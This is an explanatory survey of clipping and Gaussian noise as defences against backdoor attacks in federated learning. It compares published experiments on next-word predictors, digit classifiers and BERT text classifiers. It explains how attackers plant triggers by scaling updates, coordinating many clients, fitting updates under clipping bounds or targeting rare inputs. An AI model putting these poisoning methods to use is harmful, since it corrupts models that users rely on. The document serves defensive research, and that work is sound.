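# Gaussian noise on model updates as a defence against backdoors in federated learning, and its cost in accuracy

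## Federated learning, backdoors and differential privacy

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays where it was collected, such as on phones or in hospitals. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them. The server never sees the data, and in large systems nobody can be sure that every device is trustworthy. A few malicious clients can therefore use their updates to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give wrong outputs on inputs the attacker chooses and behave normally on the rest. One defence caps the size of every update and adds random Gaussian noise to the updates or to their average. This technique comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation's output may depend on one person's data. The noise also disturbs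 honest clients' updates, which can make the model less accurate at its ordinary task.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named the approach and gave its standard algorithm, federated averaging. Training runs in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks n clients at random (the cohort) and sends them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers, the parameters w. Each chosen client adjusts these parameters in many small steps that reduce the model's error on its own data. Its model update Δ is the difference between the parameters it ends with and the parameters it received. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the old model to get the new one, w′:

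w′ = w + (η/n) · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)

The factor η is the server's learning rate. At η = 1 the new model is exactly the average of the clients' models.

The original algorithm gives more weight to clients with more training examples. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, uses the equal weights shown here, because a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts a realistic mobile deployment at ten million clients or more, with 100 to 1,000 of them in each round, whereas experiments often use 10 or 30 per round.

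A client's update can reveal the data it was trained on. In a next-word model, for example, the update's non-zero entries can show which words a user has typed. To prevent this, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) designed a protocol, described in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, in which every pair of clients agrees on random masks that one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The masks cancel when the updates are summed, so the server learns only the sum. The protocol therefore hides malicious updates as thoroughly as honest ones.

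### Backdoors

A backdoored model gives the attacker's chosen output on inputs with a certain property, called the trigger, and works normally on other inputs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a backdoor into a classifier of US traffic signs by adding mislabelled images to its training data. The model classified 90.3% of stop signs carrying a yellow square, about the size of a sticky note, as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a clean model. Anyone who checked only that average would have seen little wrong, although accuracy on ordinary images of speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%.

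The traffic-sign model came from a single dishonest trainer. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed that one client among many can also plant a backdoor. In their text example, a model predicts the next word as a user types, and the backdoored version predicts "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". The attacker does not have to alter the input, because ordinary users trigger the backdoor by typing the phrase.

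An untargeted attack aims to make the whole model perform badly or to keep training from converging. Sun and colleagues point out that this damage is easier to detect, because overall performance falls. A backdoor leaves overall performance largely unchanged, and the defender usually does not know which inputs to test.

Averaging alone gives some protection. If one client in a cohort of 100 sends a backdoored update of ordinary size, the server divides it by 100. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this cancels most of the update's contribution and that the global model soon forgets the backdoor. But averaging does not limit the size of any update, so a client can undo the division by enlarging its update by a big enough factor. The honest clients cannot outweigh the enlarged update, especially late in training, when their own updates largely cancel one another. In the same experiments,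 one enlarged update in a single round immediately raised accuracy on the backdoor inputs to almost 100% without affecting the main task. The backdoor then faded over later rounds, faster for some triggers than for others.

### Two measures

Experiments on backdoor defences measure attack success rate and main-task accuracy. The attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of backdoor inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Main-task accuracy is accuracy on clean test data, and the drop in it shows how much the defence harms the model's normal performance.

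Suppose a model sorts images into ten equally common classes, and a defence cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 10%. If main-task accuracy is still 90%, as it was before, the defence has worked very well. If main-task accuracy has fallen to 10%, the noise has made the model useless, and it does no better than chance on images with or without a trigger. Main-task accuracy of 90% doesn't by itself show that the defence worked, because a well-made backdoor also leaves it at 90%.

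Both numbers also need a baseline. A model with no backdoor sometimes gives the attacker's output by chance. In one image test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attack's measured success rate was 10% even though the attack had failed completely, because a tenth of the images belonged to the attacker's class. On the main task, their next-word model predicted only 19.3% of words correctly under ordinary averaging, so a loss of three percentage points, modest for an image classifier, would be about a sixth of its accuracy. Dao and colleagues measure the accuracy lost to a defence in separate runs with no attacker, to separate it from any loss caused by the attack.

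### Clipping and Gaussian noise

Clipping supplies the ceiling that plain averaging lacks. It compares the Euclidean length of an update, ‖Δ‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), with a clipping bound C, and shortens the update if it is too long:

clip(Δ) = Δ · min(1, C/‖Δ‖)

With C = 5, clipping shrinks an update of length 50 to length 5 without changing its direction, and leaves an update of length 4 unchanged. After clipping, no client can contribute more than C/n to the average. The attacker may well know C, since the server can send it to every client, and can then submit an update of exactly that length. Sun et al. and Bagdasaryan et al. both test their defences against this kind of attacker.

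Clipping is hard to combine with secure aggregation because the server cannot see individual updates to clip them, and a malicious client has no reason to clip its own. Sun and colleagues suggest range proofs, which show cryptographically that a hidden value lies within a limit, but in 2019 they described efficient versions as an open research problem.

The second step is the noise. For every parameter the server draws a random number from a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the noise goes on the average, the whole round becomes

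w′ = w + η · [ (clip(Δ₁) + … + clip(Δₙ))/n + Z ],

where Z is the list of random draws, one per parameter. Some researchers choose σ by experiment, just large enough to stop the backdoors they try. Others derive it from a privacy guarantee.

### Differential privacy

The theory began with databases. An analyst publishes an average computed from, say, hospital admissions, and the result should barely depend on whether any one patient's row is in the table. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, give the usual definition. A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

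P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ is 0, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 22,000 at ε = 10. Analysts who publish simple statistics usually keep ε below 1, while deep learning practitioners have come to accept ε ≤ 10, according to Ponomareva and colleagues. The term δ allows for cases that break the e^ε limit. It should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because in the worst case each record has a probability δ of being exposed.

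The definition of differential privacy still applies when the extra record comes from an attacker. If D contains an attacker's contribution and D′ does not, the same inequality limits how far that contribution can shift the probabilities of the trained model's behaviour. This is the formal link between privacy noise and backdoors.

The noise needed for a differential privacy guarantee depends on sensitivity, the largest distance one record can move the published quantity. An average of unclipped updates has unlimited sensitivity, since one update can be arbitrarily long. If the updates from n clients are each clipped to a maximum length C, and a whole client counts as one record, deleting one client's update (replacing it with zeros) moves the average by at most C/n. Swapping it for a different update can move the average by up to 2C/n, so ε values based on different conventions are not directly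 comparable.

The Gaussian mechanism adds normal noise in proportion to the sensitivity s. In its classical form, valid for ε below 1, it is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

σ = s · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

The noise multiplier z is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation σ to the sensitivity s. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, z is about 9.7. With C = 1 and a cohort of 100, the sensitivity of the average is 0.01, so the noise on each parameter of the average needs a standard deviation of about 0.097. With a cohort of 1,000, it needs a standard deviation of about 0.0097.

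This guarantee covers one release of one average, but training releases a new average every round. Under the simplest composition rule, the totals for ε and δ are the sums of their values over all rounds. A thousand rounds at ε = 0.5 therefore add up to ε = 500, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee. More precise accounting gives smaller totals for the same noise. Differential privacy is also invariant to post-processing, which means that no later computation on a noised result can weaken the result's guarantee without going back to the private data.

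The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record. A record may be one training example or all the data of one client, and a guarantee for each example is much weaker when applied to a whole client. Ponomareva and colleagues consider a user who may contribute up to 20 examples. Training that protects each example with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ protects the user only with ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) built protection for whole users into federated averaging in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*. The client is the natural unit for backdoors, because an attacker who controls a client controls all of its examples and can also rewrite its update.

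### Where the noise enters

Noise can enter federated training at four places:

- During client training. In the usual form, which *Are We There Yet?* (2021) describes, a client computes a gradient (the direction of adjustment) on a batch of its own data, adds noise, and sends the result to the server. This normally protects single records, and papers on backdoors tend to call it local differential privacy.
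- On each update. The client, or a server that can see single updates, adds noise to the complete update before averaging.
- On the average. The server adds a single set of random draws after it has averaged the clipped updates. With σ set by the Gaussian mechanism this is central differential privacy, which protects whole clients.
- On the finished model. The server limits the length of the model's whole parameter list and adds noise to the parameters themselves.

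A defence's name does not reliably show where clipping and noise are applied. Dao and colleagues list a defence called WeakDP among those that clip and noise the model after aggregation, whereas Sun and colleagues use "weak differential privacy" for clipping the updates and adding a small amount of noise. At η = 1, adding the noise Z to the average update or to the new model gives the same result, w plus the average plus Z. The two approaches differ in what the server clips, and therefore in what any guarantee covers.

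A value of σ for noise on each update needs converting before anyone can compare it with a value for noise on the average. Suppose each of n clients adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter of its update. The average then contains the noise term (Z₁ + … + Zₙ)/n. Variances of independent draws add, so the sum has variance nσ². Dividing by n divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n, and the standard deviation on the average is

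σ/√n.

If each of 100 clients adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to its update, the noise on the average of the updates has standard deviation 0.01. The server would get the same result by adding noise with standard deviation 0.01 directly to the average.

The conversion assumes that all n clients add their noise. If m malicious clients leave theirs out, the noise in the average has standard deviation σ√(n − m)/n. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, this is about 5% less than σ/√n. Noise added during client training has no such simple conversion, because each later training step starts from parameters that earlier noise has changed.

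## How clipping and noise act on a backdoor

The argument for adding noise to clipped updates has four premises:

1. A backdoor comes from few clients.
2. Clipping caps each client's push on the average at C/n.
3. The noise is about as large as that push.
4. The main task survives because many honest clients keep reinforcing it.

If all four premises hold, the noise hides the attacker's contribution, but the contribution that honest clients share is large enough to stand out. There is an objection to each premise.

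### Few malicious clients

When updates can be any size, an attacker needs to control few clients. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 50% backdoor accuracy with 8 malicious clients, whereas an attacker who could only tamper with training data needed 400. Clipping stops a client from enlarging its update, so an attacker would naturally try to control more clients. If m of the n clients in a cohort send the same update, clipped to norm C, they shift the average by mC/n.

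The number of malicious clients in a round, m, also varies, because the server picks clients at random. If one client in 30 is malicious and the server picks 30 clients per round, a round contains one malicious client on average, but about 8% of rounds contain three or more.

Even with differential privacy, protection depends on how many training examples an attacker can alter. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) combines proofs with experiments on centralised training. Private training resisted attackers who could alter only a few examples but failed against those who could alter enough. The attacks in the experiments did less damage than the theory allowed, so the proofs probably understate the protection.

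Noise also suppresses what honest minorities contribute, because they are few, like attackers. Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, use private training to find unusual examples, which a noisy model fails to learn. They point out that other researchers had reported the same effect as a harm, because private models lose much more accuracy on underrepresented groups.

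### The cap on each push

The cap C/n holds against every attack if the server can enforce clipping. But C has to be large enough for honest updates, and a malicious update can be as long as C. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues on handwritten digits, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. With C = 5, one of the bounds they tried, a malicious update could be 2.5 times that length.

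Clipping favours the main task only if it shortens malicious contributions more than honest ones. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, examined this assumption in centralised training. They retrained a classifier of clothing images on a dataset to which they had added 1% of images with a small white square and a false label. In the early stages, the gradients from these images were much longer than those from clean images. The difference shrank as the model learned the backdoor, because the patched images no longer required large changes to the model. Clipping therefore shortens the malicious gradients most while the model is still learning the backdoor.

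Clipping has little effect on attacks that produce small updates. In a test in *HaS-Nets* (2020), conventional backdoor attacks succeeded only 10–20% of the time against a clipping bound of 4.0 and a little noise, but an attack with altered labels succeeded 63% of the time. The paper suggests that the altered labels produce smaller gradients, which pass under the bound. On a second network, where the noise level varied, the conventional attack did better than the altered-label attack, possibly because random noise disturbs small gradients more than large ones. If both explanations are right, there is good reason to combine clipping and noise, since clipping weakens large updates and noise disrupts small ones.

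### One push against one round of noise

How the noise compares in size with a malicious client's effect on the average depends on C, n and σ. For example, with the values from the digit experiment by Sun and colleagues (C = 5, n = 30 and one malicious client in every round), that client can move the average by at most 5/30, or 0.167.

The noise has a component along the same direction. Write the direction as u, a list of numbers with Euclidean length 1. The component is u₁Z₁ + u₂Z₂ + …, and since the draws are independent, its variance is

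σ² · (u₁² + u₂² + …) = σ².

Along any one direction fixed in advance, the noise therefore has standard deviation σ, however many parameters the model has. (The noise in all the other directions accounts for most of the harm to accuracy.)

The value of σ in the experiment is uncertain because the text gives a variance of 0.025, which makes σ = 0.158, while a figure caption gives σ = 0.025. It is also unclear whether the experiment adds noise to each update or to their average. If noise is added to each of 30 updates, averaging them reduces its standard deviation by a factor of √30, about 5.5.

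| Reading of the noise level | Where the noise goes | Noise on the average, along one direction | Push divided by noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| σ = 0.025 | on the average | 0.025 | 6.7 |
| σ = 0.025 | on each update | 0.0046 | 36.5 |
| variance 0.025 (σ = 0.158) | on the average | 0.158 | 1.05 |
| variance 0.025 (σ = 0.158) | on each update | 0.029 | 5.8 |

Sun and colleagues report that the noise helped where clipping at 5 had not been enough. The noise and the push are about equal under only one of the four readings, so under the other three the noise must have helped in some way other than by masking the push.

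A larger cohort makes the third premise easier to satisfy, as long as the number of malicious clients does not grow with it. With C = 5 and n = 1,000, one client moves the average by at most 0.005, a fifth of the noise at σ = 0.025. But if one client in 30 is malicious, the cohort contains about 33 malicious clients, which together can move the average by 0.167, as much as a single malicious client can in a cohort of 30.

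Even noise as large as the push does not cancel it, because the noise has mean zero and is as likely to move the model further towards the backdoor as away from it. As a simplification, suppose the backdoor works whenever the model has moved at least 0.15 in the attacker's direction. Without noise, a push of 0.167 always succeeds. With noise of σ = 0.158 on the averaged update, it succeeds in about 54% of rounds. If the backdoor instead needs a movement of 0.20, the push always fails without noise, and adding noise helps the attacker by raising the chance of success to about 42%.

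### Repeated pushes and honest correction

A malicious client that takes part in every round can push in the same direction each time. After T rounds its pushes add up to TC/n. The sum of T independent noise draws has standard deviation σ√T. The ratio of push to noise is then

√T · C/(nσ).

The ratio of total push to accumulated noise grows without limit with the number of rounds. If one push roughly equals one round of noise, 100 rounds give a total push of 16.7 and accumulated noise of 1.58, a ratio of about 10.5.

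This calculation assumes that nothing undoes the pushes. Honest clients may do so, because their training can pull the model back. Let x be the model's displacement in the attacker's direction, and suppose that each round of honest training removes a fraction λ of it. The displacement then follows

x′ = (1 − λ)x + C/n + noise,

where the noise has standard deviation σ. For λ between 0 and 1, the displacement settles around an average of C/(nλ), at which the honest clients remove exactly as much per round as the attacker adds. The leftover noise from all earlier rounds settles at a standard deviation of σ/√(λ(2 − λ)). Dividing one by the other gives the long-run ratio of push to noise:

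(C/(nσ)) · √((2 − λ)/λ).

The next table uses the reading most favourable to the noise, σ = 0.158 on the average.

| Fraction undone each round (λ) | Average displacement | Accumulated noise | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 0.36 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 16.7 | 1.12 | 14.9 |

The ratio never falls below its value for a single round, because honest training removes old noise along with old pushes. Correction does reduce the displacement itself, which is fifty times smaller at λ = 0.5 than at λ = 0.01. Zero-mean noise has no effect on the average displacement, so it does not remove a backdoor by itself, and the defence also depends on other conditions.

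A malicious client that takes part rarely displaces the model less relative to the noise. If it joins only one round in ten, its average displacement falls to a tenth, while the server keeps adding noise in every round. At λ = 0.1, the average displacement is then 0.17 and the accumulated noise is 0.36, so the ratio of displacement to noise drops from 4.6 to about 0.5.

Honest data must also correct the backdoor. Sun and colleagues gave honest clients correctly labelled examples of the images the attacker wanted the model to misclassify, and noted that these clients could repair the model. If a trigger never appears in honest clients' data, their training does not directly correct the model's response to it, so λ may be close to zero. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker controlling fewer than 1% of participants could keep a model from unlearning its backdoor, although this result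 was without clipping.

The remaining condition is that the backdoor is fragile. A real backdoor depends on many parameters, and noise changes all of them. If the backdoor needs a precise combination of values, almost any change weakens it, and honest training then restores the main task without restoring the backdoor. Noise would then remove a backdoor even when it cannot mask the push. Some backdoors may not be fragile. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, saw an unexpected pattern of attack success when they trained an image classifier with heavy noise, a small clipping bound and a small learning rate. They suspect that the model could hardly learn the ordinary images but retained the trigger because it is striking and identical in every poisoned image.

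The fourth premise, that honest reinforcement protects the main task, is plausible early in training but has a similar weak point later. If 29 honest clients out of 30 agree on a movement of 0.5 in some direction, they move the average by 0.48, almost three times as far as the attacker can, but this common movement shrinks late in training. Hong and colleagues observed the same problem in centralised training, where the noise stays constant while the gradients shrink as the model learns. They suggest adjusting the noise to the average gradient length of the previous pass through the data, which would give up the privacy guarantee.

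### Whether clipping or noise does the work

Several studies of centralised training vary clipping and noise separately, mostly using differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, DP-SGD computes a gradient for every example in a small batch, clips each gradient to a maximum length C, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to the sum of the clipped gradients. Each training example corresponds to a client, and the batch to the cohort. The attacker is weaker than in federated learning because it can only insert bad examples, while the trainer computes the gradients.

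In the backdoor experiment by Du and colleagues, clipping produced almost all of the drop in attack success. They inverted four pixels in the corner of some images of handwritten digits and labelled each one as the next digit up. With 1% of the images poisoned, ordinary training gave an attack success rate of 97.12% and main-task accuracy of 98.95%. Clipping at C = 1 without noise cut attack success to 0.35% and left accuracy at 97.84%. Adding noise with z = 0.1 changed these figures only slightly, to 0.28% and 97.7%. The experiment is a weak test of the value of noise, because clipping alone brought attack success below 1%.

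In another experiment in the same paper, Du and colleagues mixed images of letters into the digits and trained a network to compress and reconstruct the images. They counted badly reconstructed images as outliers and scored the detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. With 10% letters in the training data, the score was 72.16 for ordinary training, 77.8 with clipping alone and 97.07 with clipping and noise at z = 10, so adding noise helped more than clipping alone. With only 0.1% letters, ordinary training already scored 99.92, and the same heavy noise lowered the score to 90.24. Keeping the network from learning the outliers took more noise when there were more of them.

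Hong and colleagues also found that the effects of clipping and noise depend on the number of poisoned examples. Their targeted attack resembles a backdoor, but it makes a model misclassify one chosen input and uses no trigger. With a single poisoned example, clipping was usually enough. On a simple model of customers' purchases, a bound of 0.1 without noise cut attack success from 46.58% to 9.33%. Noise helped preserve accuracy in one case, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Clipping alone cut attack success from 50% to 21% but reduced the model's accuracy by 48%. With z = 0.4, the attack success rate was nearly the same, and accuracy fell by 15%.

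When the attacker could add many poisoned examples to the purchase data, clipping no longer stopped the attack. Attack success stayed above 94% at every bound, although the average number of poisoned examples needed rose from about 1 to 5.4. Noise at z = 0.4 cut attack success to 7.14%, but the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy. Hong and colleagues' explanation matches the √T calculation. Several poisoned gradients can each stay within the clipping bound and still add up to a large change in the model, and an attacker with enough of them can also average out the noise, since its mean is zero. Averaging out the noise takes many more poisoned examples than getting around the bound. A malicious client that takes part in many rounds is in much the same position.

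Noise did not help against some of the attacks in the study. When Hong and colleagues flipped labels at random to lower overall accuracy, clipping with a bound of 4.0 cut the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%, but adding noise increased the loss again. Neither clipping nor noise helped against a stronger untargeted attack on the same model.

Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, tested privacy noise without clipping. They trained a simple model to tell handwritten 3s from 5s using objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the function that training minimises. The attacker replaced five training examples with mislabelled copies of a target image. Their vulnerability score is 0 if the defence returns the model's error on the target to its level before the attack, and 1 if the defence makes no difference. The median score was 9.23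 at ε = 2 and 27.28 at ε = 0.5, so the model did worse on the target with the defence than without it, and the stronger privacy setting (ε = 0.5) increased the error further.

Oprea and Jagielski then ran DP-SGD with clipping and no noise. It did better than ordinary training in 45% of cases at C = 0.1, 60% at C = 0.2 and 50% at C = 0.4. This protection is weak but much better than the noise gave, and they conclude that clipping probably explains much of the success of private training against poisoning. Attackers can adapt to clipping. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) designed poisoning attacks on DP-SGD to measure how much privacy it gives in practice, and the later paper calls these attacks clipping-aware.

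The vulnerability score penalises noise heavily because it also counts errors that the noise itself causes. Oprea and Jagielski defend this choice by arguing that a wrong answer is wrong whatever its cause. The cause matters more for a backdoor, because the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. With two classes, any error on the target produces that answer, but with ten classes a random error will usually produce a different one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that noise damages a model, but weaker evidence that noise strengthens backdoors.

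A later study of text classifiers gives noise a larger role. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, put a trigger phrase in front of fewer than 0.5% of the training texts. On a convolutional network that sorts encyclopedia entries by topic (the DBPedia dataset), noise at z = 0.005 cut attack success from 95.0% to 0.2%, while accuracy went from 98.3% to 97.5%. These runs seem to have kept a loose clipping bound of 1, at which clipping did little by itself. Tight clipping without noise worked equally well on the same network. On BERT, a much larger language model, Xu and colleagues also found settings at which neither step achieved much alone and the two together did:

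| Dataset | Clipping alone: attack success (accuracy) | Noise alone: attack success (accuracy) | Both: attack success (accuracy) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDb film reviews | 50.1% (87.4%) | 90.8% (87.5%) | 33.9% (86.8%) |
| DBPedia entries | 99.4% (99.1%) | 99.2% (99.1%) | 44.5% (99.2%) |
| TREC questions | 95.1% (92.8%) | 80.2% (87.2%) | 30.8% (87.4%) |

Masking cannot explain these results, because at z = 0.005 the largest push from one poisoned example is 200 times the noise along the same direction. The noise is large only when added up over all parameters. Across the convolutional network's 4.3 million or so parameters, its total length is roughly ten times the clipping bound. This fits the idea that noise breaks fragile backdoors by moving the model in many directions at once. It also fits Oprea and Jagielski's explanation for the extra benefit of noise in the experiment by Sun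 and colleagues. They suggest that DP-SGD may change training in ways that the privacy theory does not describe, but add that a few runs of a randomised algorithm are weak evidence.

On images, the accuracy lost by relying on noise varies widely with the attack. *Witches' Brew* (2020) presents an attack whose poisoned images are distributed like clean ones. On CIFAR-10, pushing its success below 15% with privacy noise reduced validation accuracy by over 20%. Razmi and colleagues used a conventional small-patch trigger on the same dataset. When they poisoned half of the images in one class, more noise lowered both attack success and accuracy, at rates that depended on the optimiser. When they poisoned only a tenth of the class, DP-SGD held attack success to 1% or less with 88.67% accuracy, compared with 91.24% for ordinary training.

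In their wider comparison, Razmi and colleagues got the best combination of accuracy and low attack success from a version of PATE without noise. PATE trains many separate "teacher" models (200 by default) on different parts of the data and uses their votes to label examples for a final model. It normally adds noise to the votes for privacy. The noise-free version also discarded every example on which too few teachers agreed.

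## Small noise chosen by experiment

Weak differential privacy means clipping model updates and then adding a small amount of Gaussian noise, with σ chosen by trial. Sun and colleagues, who use the term, explain that reasonable privacy requires relatively large noise. They were trying to stop attacks, so they added only as much noise as seemed necessary against the ones they tested.

With σ = 0, the method only clips updates. Adding noise with a large enough σ to the averaged update makes it central differential privacy. For the small values in between, any ε they imply is usually too large to be useful.

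In the digit experiment by Sun and colleagues, one client can shift the average by at most 0.167, so the noise multiplier z is 0.15 if the noise on the average has σ = 0.025. Differential privacy with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 needs a z of about 9.7 for a single round, which is about 65 times as much noise. If their noise level is instead read as σ = 0.158, z is 0.95 and the gap is about tenfold. This comparison overstates the gap somewhat because it ignores the random choice of clients in each round, which strengthens privacy.

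### Next-word prediction

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping and noise on their next-word model in 2018. They called the defence participant-level differential privacy and used 1,000 clients per round, to match the private language-model training of McMahan, Ramage and colleagues. They varied the clipping bound and the noise directly instead of aiming for a particular ε, which makes this an early test of noise chosen by trial.

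Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave the attacker a fixed share of the cohort in one round and measured backdoor accuracy right after it. The attacker knew the clipping bound and scaled its updates to fit within it. In one series of runs, they held the noise at σ = 0.01 and varied the clipping bound, and in another they held the bound at 15 and varied the noise.

The backdoor remained effective when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the cohort, or 50 of 1,000 clients. With noise of 0.1, backdoor accuracy was still 25%. Lower clipping bounds and stronger noise made the attack ineffective but greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that the defence weakens backdoors only by reducing accuracy on the main task.

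The results varied a lot between trigger sentences. Five of the ten sentences are missing from the per-sentence results at a bound of 15 because their backdoored models exceeded that bound. In a separate measurement without this defence, the update that planted "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is" had length 53.3. Replacing "is" with the rarer word "tastes" reduced the length to 26.7. A backdoor on an unusual phrase therefore needs a smaller change to the model, and clipping does less to stop it.

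The attack was more sensitive to clipping than to noise, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute to the distance between the backdoored model and the global one. In each of their two series of experiments, they varied one setting and held the other fixed, so a combination they did not try, such as a somewhat lower clipping bound with moderate noise, might have stopped the attack with less loss of accuracy.

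### Handwritten digits

Sun and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion a year later. They used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and treated each of 3,383 writers as a client with roughly 100 images. The server picked 30 clients per round, and each trained a five-layer network on its own images for five passes.

The attacker wanted the model to read sevens as ones when they were written by certain target writers. With 30 target writers, there were around 300 such images. In the tests of clipping and noise, each round included one malicious client, which is equivalent to an attacker controlling 3.3% of all clients.

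Sun and colleagues first tested the attack without noise. They had a malicious client appear at fixed intervals, because the attack worked slightly better that way than when the server picked clients at random. The attack weakened when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious. It also weakened as the number of target writers rose from 10 to 50, because the model had to learn more exceptions and honest clients had more correctly labelled examples to repair it with.

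They then tried clipping bounds of 3, 5 and 10. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on the main task, while a bound of 5 did not stop it. Adding the small noise at a bound of 5 weakened the attack further without hurting overall performance much.

This is modest evidence for noise, because tighter clipping solved the same problem without it. Sun and colleagues don't show whether noise adds anything at a clipping bound of 3. Noise would be more useful where the server cannot clip so tightly, for example because many honest updates have large norms.

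Sun and colleagues show that some reasonable values of the clipping bound and the noise work, but they leave methods for choosing those values to later research. They also doubt that their attack was the strongest possible. An attacker could calculate the most harmful update that fits the bound, or plan its updates over several rounds.

### Why the two verdicts differ

The experiments differ in almost every respect that matters for the defence. The table assumes that the server adds the noise to a plain average.

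| | Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Predicting the next word | Recognising ten digits |
| Malicious clients per round | 50 of 1,000 | 1 of 30 |
| Rounds with an attacker | One | Every round |
| Clipping bound in the noise test | 15 | 5 |
| Largest malicious push on the average | 0.75 | 0.167 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 0.025 or 0.158 |
| Push divided by noise | 7.5 | 6.7 or 1.05 |
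| Honest clients with correct examples of the backdoor inputs | No | Yes |

If σ was 0.025 in the digit experiment, the noise was about as large relative to the attacker's push as in the word-prediction experiment. Yet it did little harm to the digit classifier. Model size probably explains part of the difference. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) reused the settings of the word-prediction model, which has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 200 parameters for each, or 10 million parameters for the vocabulary alone. Noise with σ = 0.1 on that many parameters has a total length of about 316, while the average of the clipped updates can be at most 15 long. The total noise is therefore much larger than the useful update, although the attacker's push is still 7.5 times as large as the noise in the direction of the push.

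A larger model may also have more capacity to learn a backdoor. Both earlier papers raise this possibility, and Wang and colleagues tested it. Backdoors were easier to insert in a wide image network than in a narrow one, and shrinking a text classifier also made the attack harder. However, the smaller models did worse on their main tasks.

Honest clients' correct examples matter too. In the digit experiment, training on them could undo the attacker's work round after round. In the word-prediction experiment, honest clients had none, and the measurement came before later rounds could have corrected anything. The papers also judge success differently. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if backdoor accuracy is high for even one round, since someone may use the model in that state, whereas Sun and colleagues look at the whole course of training.

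Both papers found that clipping limits the attack considerably, and both found settings at which some noise was not enough or not needed. They disagree mainly about how much the noise reduces accuracy, with a smaller reduction on the digit task.

### Inputs that honest clients rarely hold

Wang and colleagues removed the main advantage the defender had in the digit experiment. Their edge-case backdoors target natural inputs that the model would normally classify correctly but that rarely occur in the training data, so honest clients have few examples with which to correct the model.

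They also give a theoretical reason why such backdoors are hard to stop by clipping. Suppose small changes to N chosen inputs, each of length at most ε (here a distance, not the privacy parameter), can make a network misclassify them. Under certain conditions, there is then a change Δ to the weights of one layer that makes the network misclassify the unaltered inputs and leaves its other training examples unaffected. Its size is at most

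‖Δ‖ ≤ ε√N / ρ,

where ρ measures how distinct the training examples are in that layer's representation. A second bound shows that the change must be large if a backdoor input closely resembles an ordinary one. Inputs unlike the rest can therefore need only a small change, which can fit under a clipping bound. The theorem establishes that a suitable change exists. It does not show that a few clients can bring it about through averaging, which is a matter for experiment.

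One of the experiments nearly repeated the digit test by Sun and colleagues, with 3,383 clients, 30 per round, and an attacker who wanted sevens read as ones. This time the sevens came from old Swedish church records, in a handwriting style missing from the honest clients' data. The clipping bound was 2, tighter than the bound of 3 that had stopped the earlier attack, and the attacker took part in only one round in ten. Training started from a model that was already 88% accurate.

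Wang and colleagues ran similar attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs and on a classifier of positive and negative tweets. They compared an attacker who could only change its training data with one who could also control its training and keep its update within a chosen length. The second attacker got past every defence they considered, including clipping and weak differential privacy, when the length was chosen carefully. The rare inputs plausibly explain why this result differs from the earlier one, but the attack and the starting model were also different.

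In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues gave some of the rare inputs, correctly labelled, to honest clients. The attack became less effective on all five tasks as honest clients held a larger share of these examples, but it was still relatively strong when they held half.

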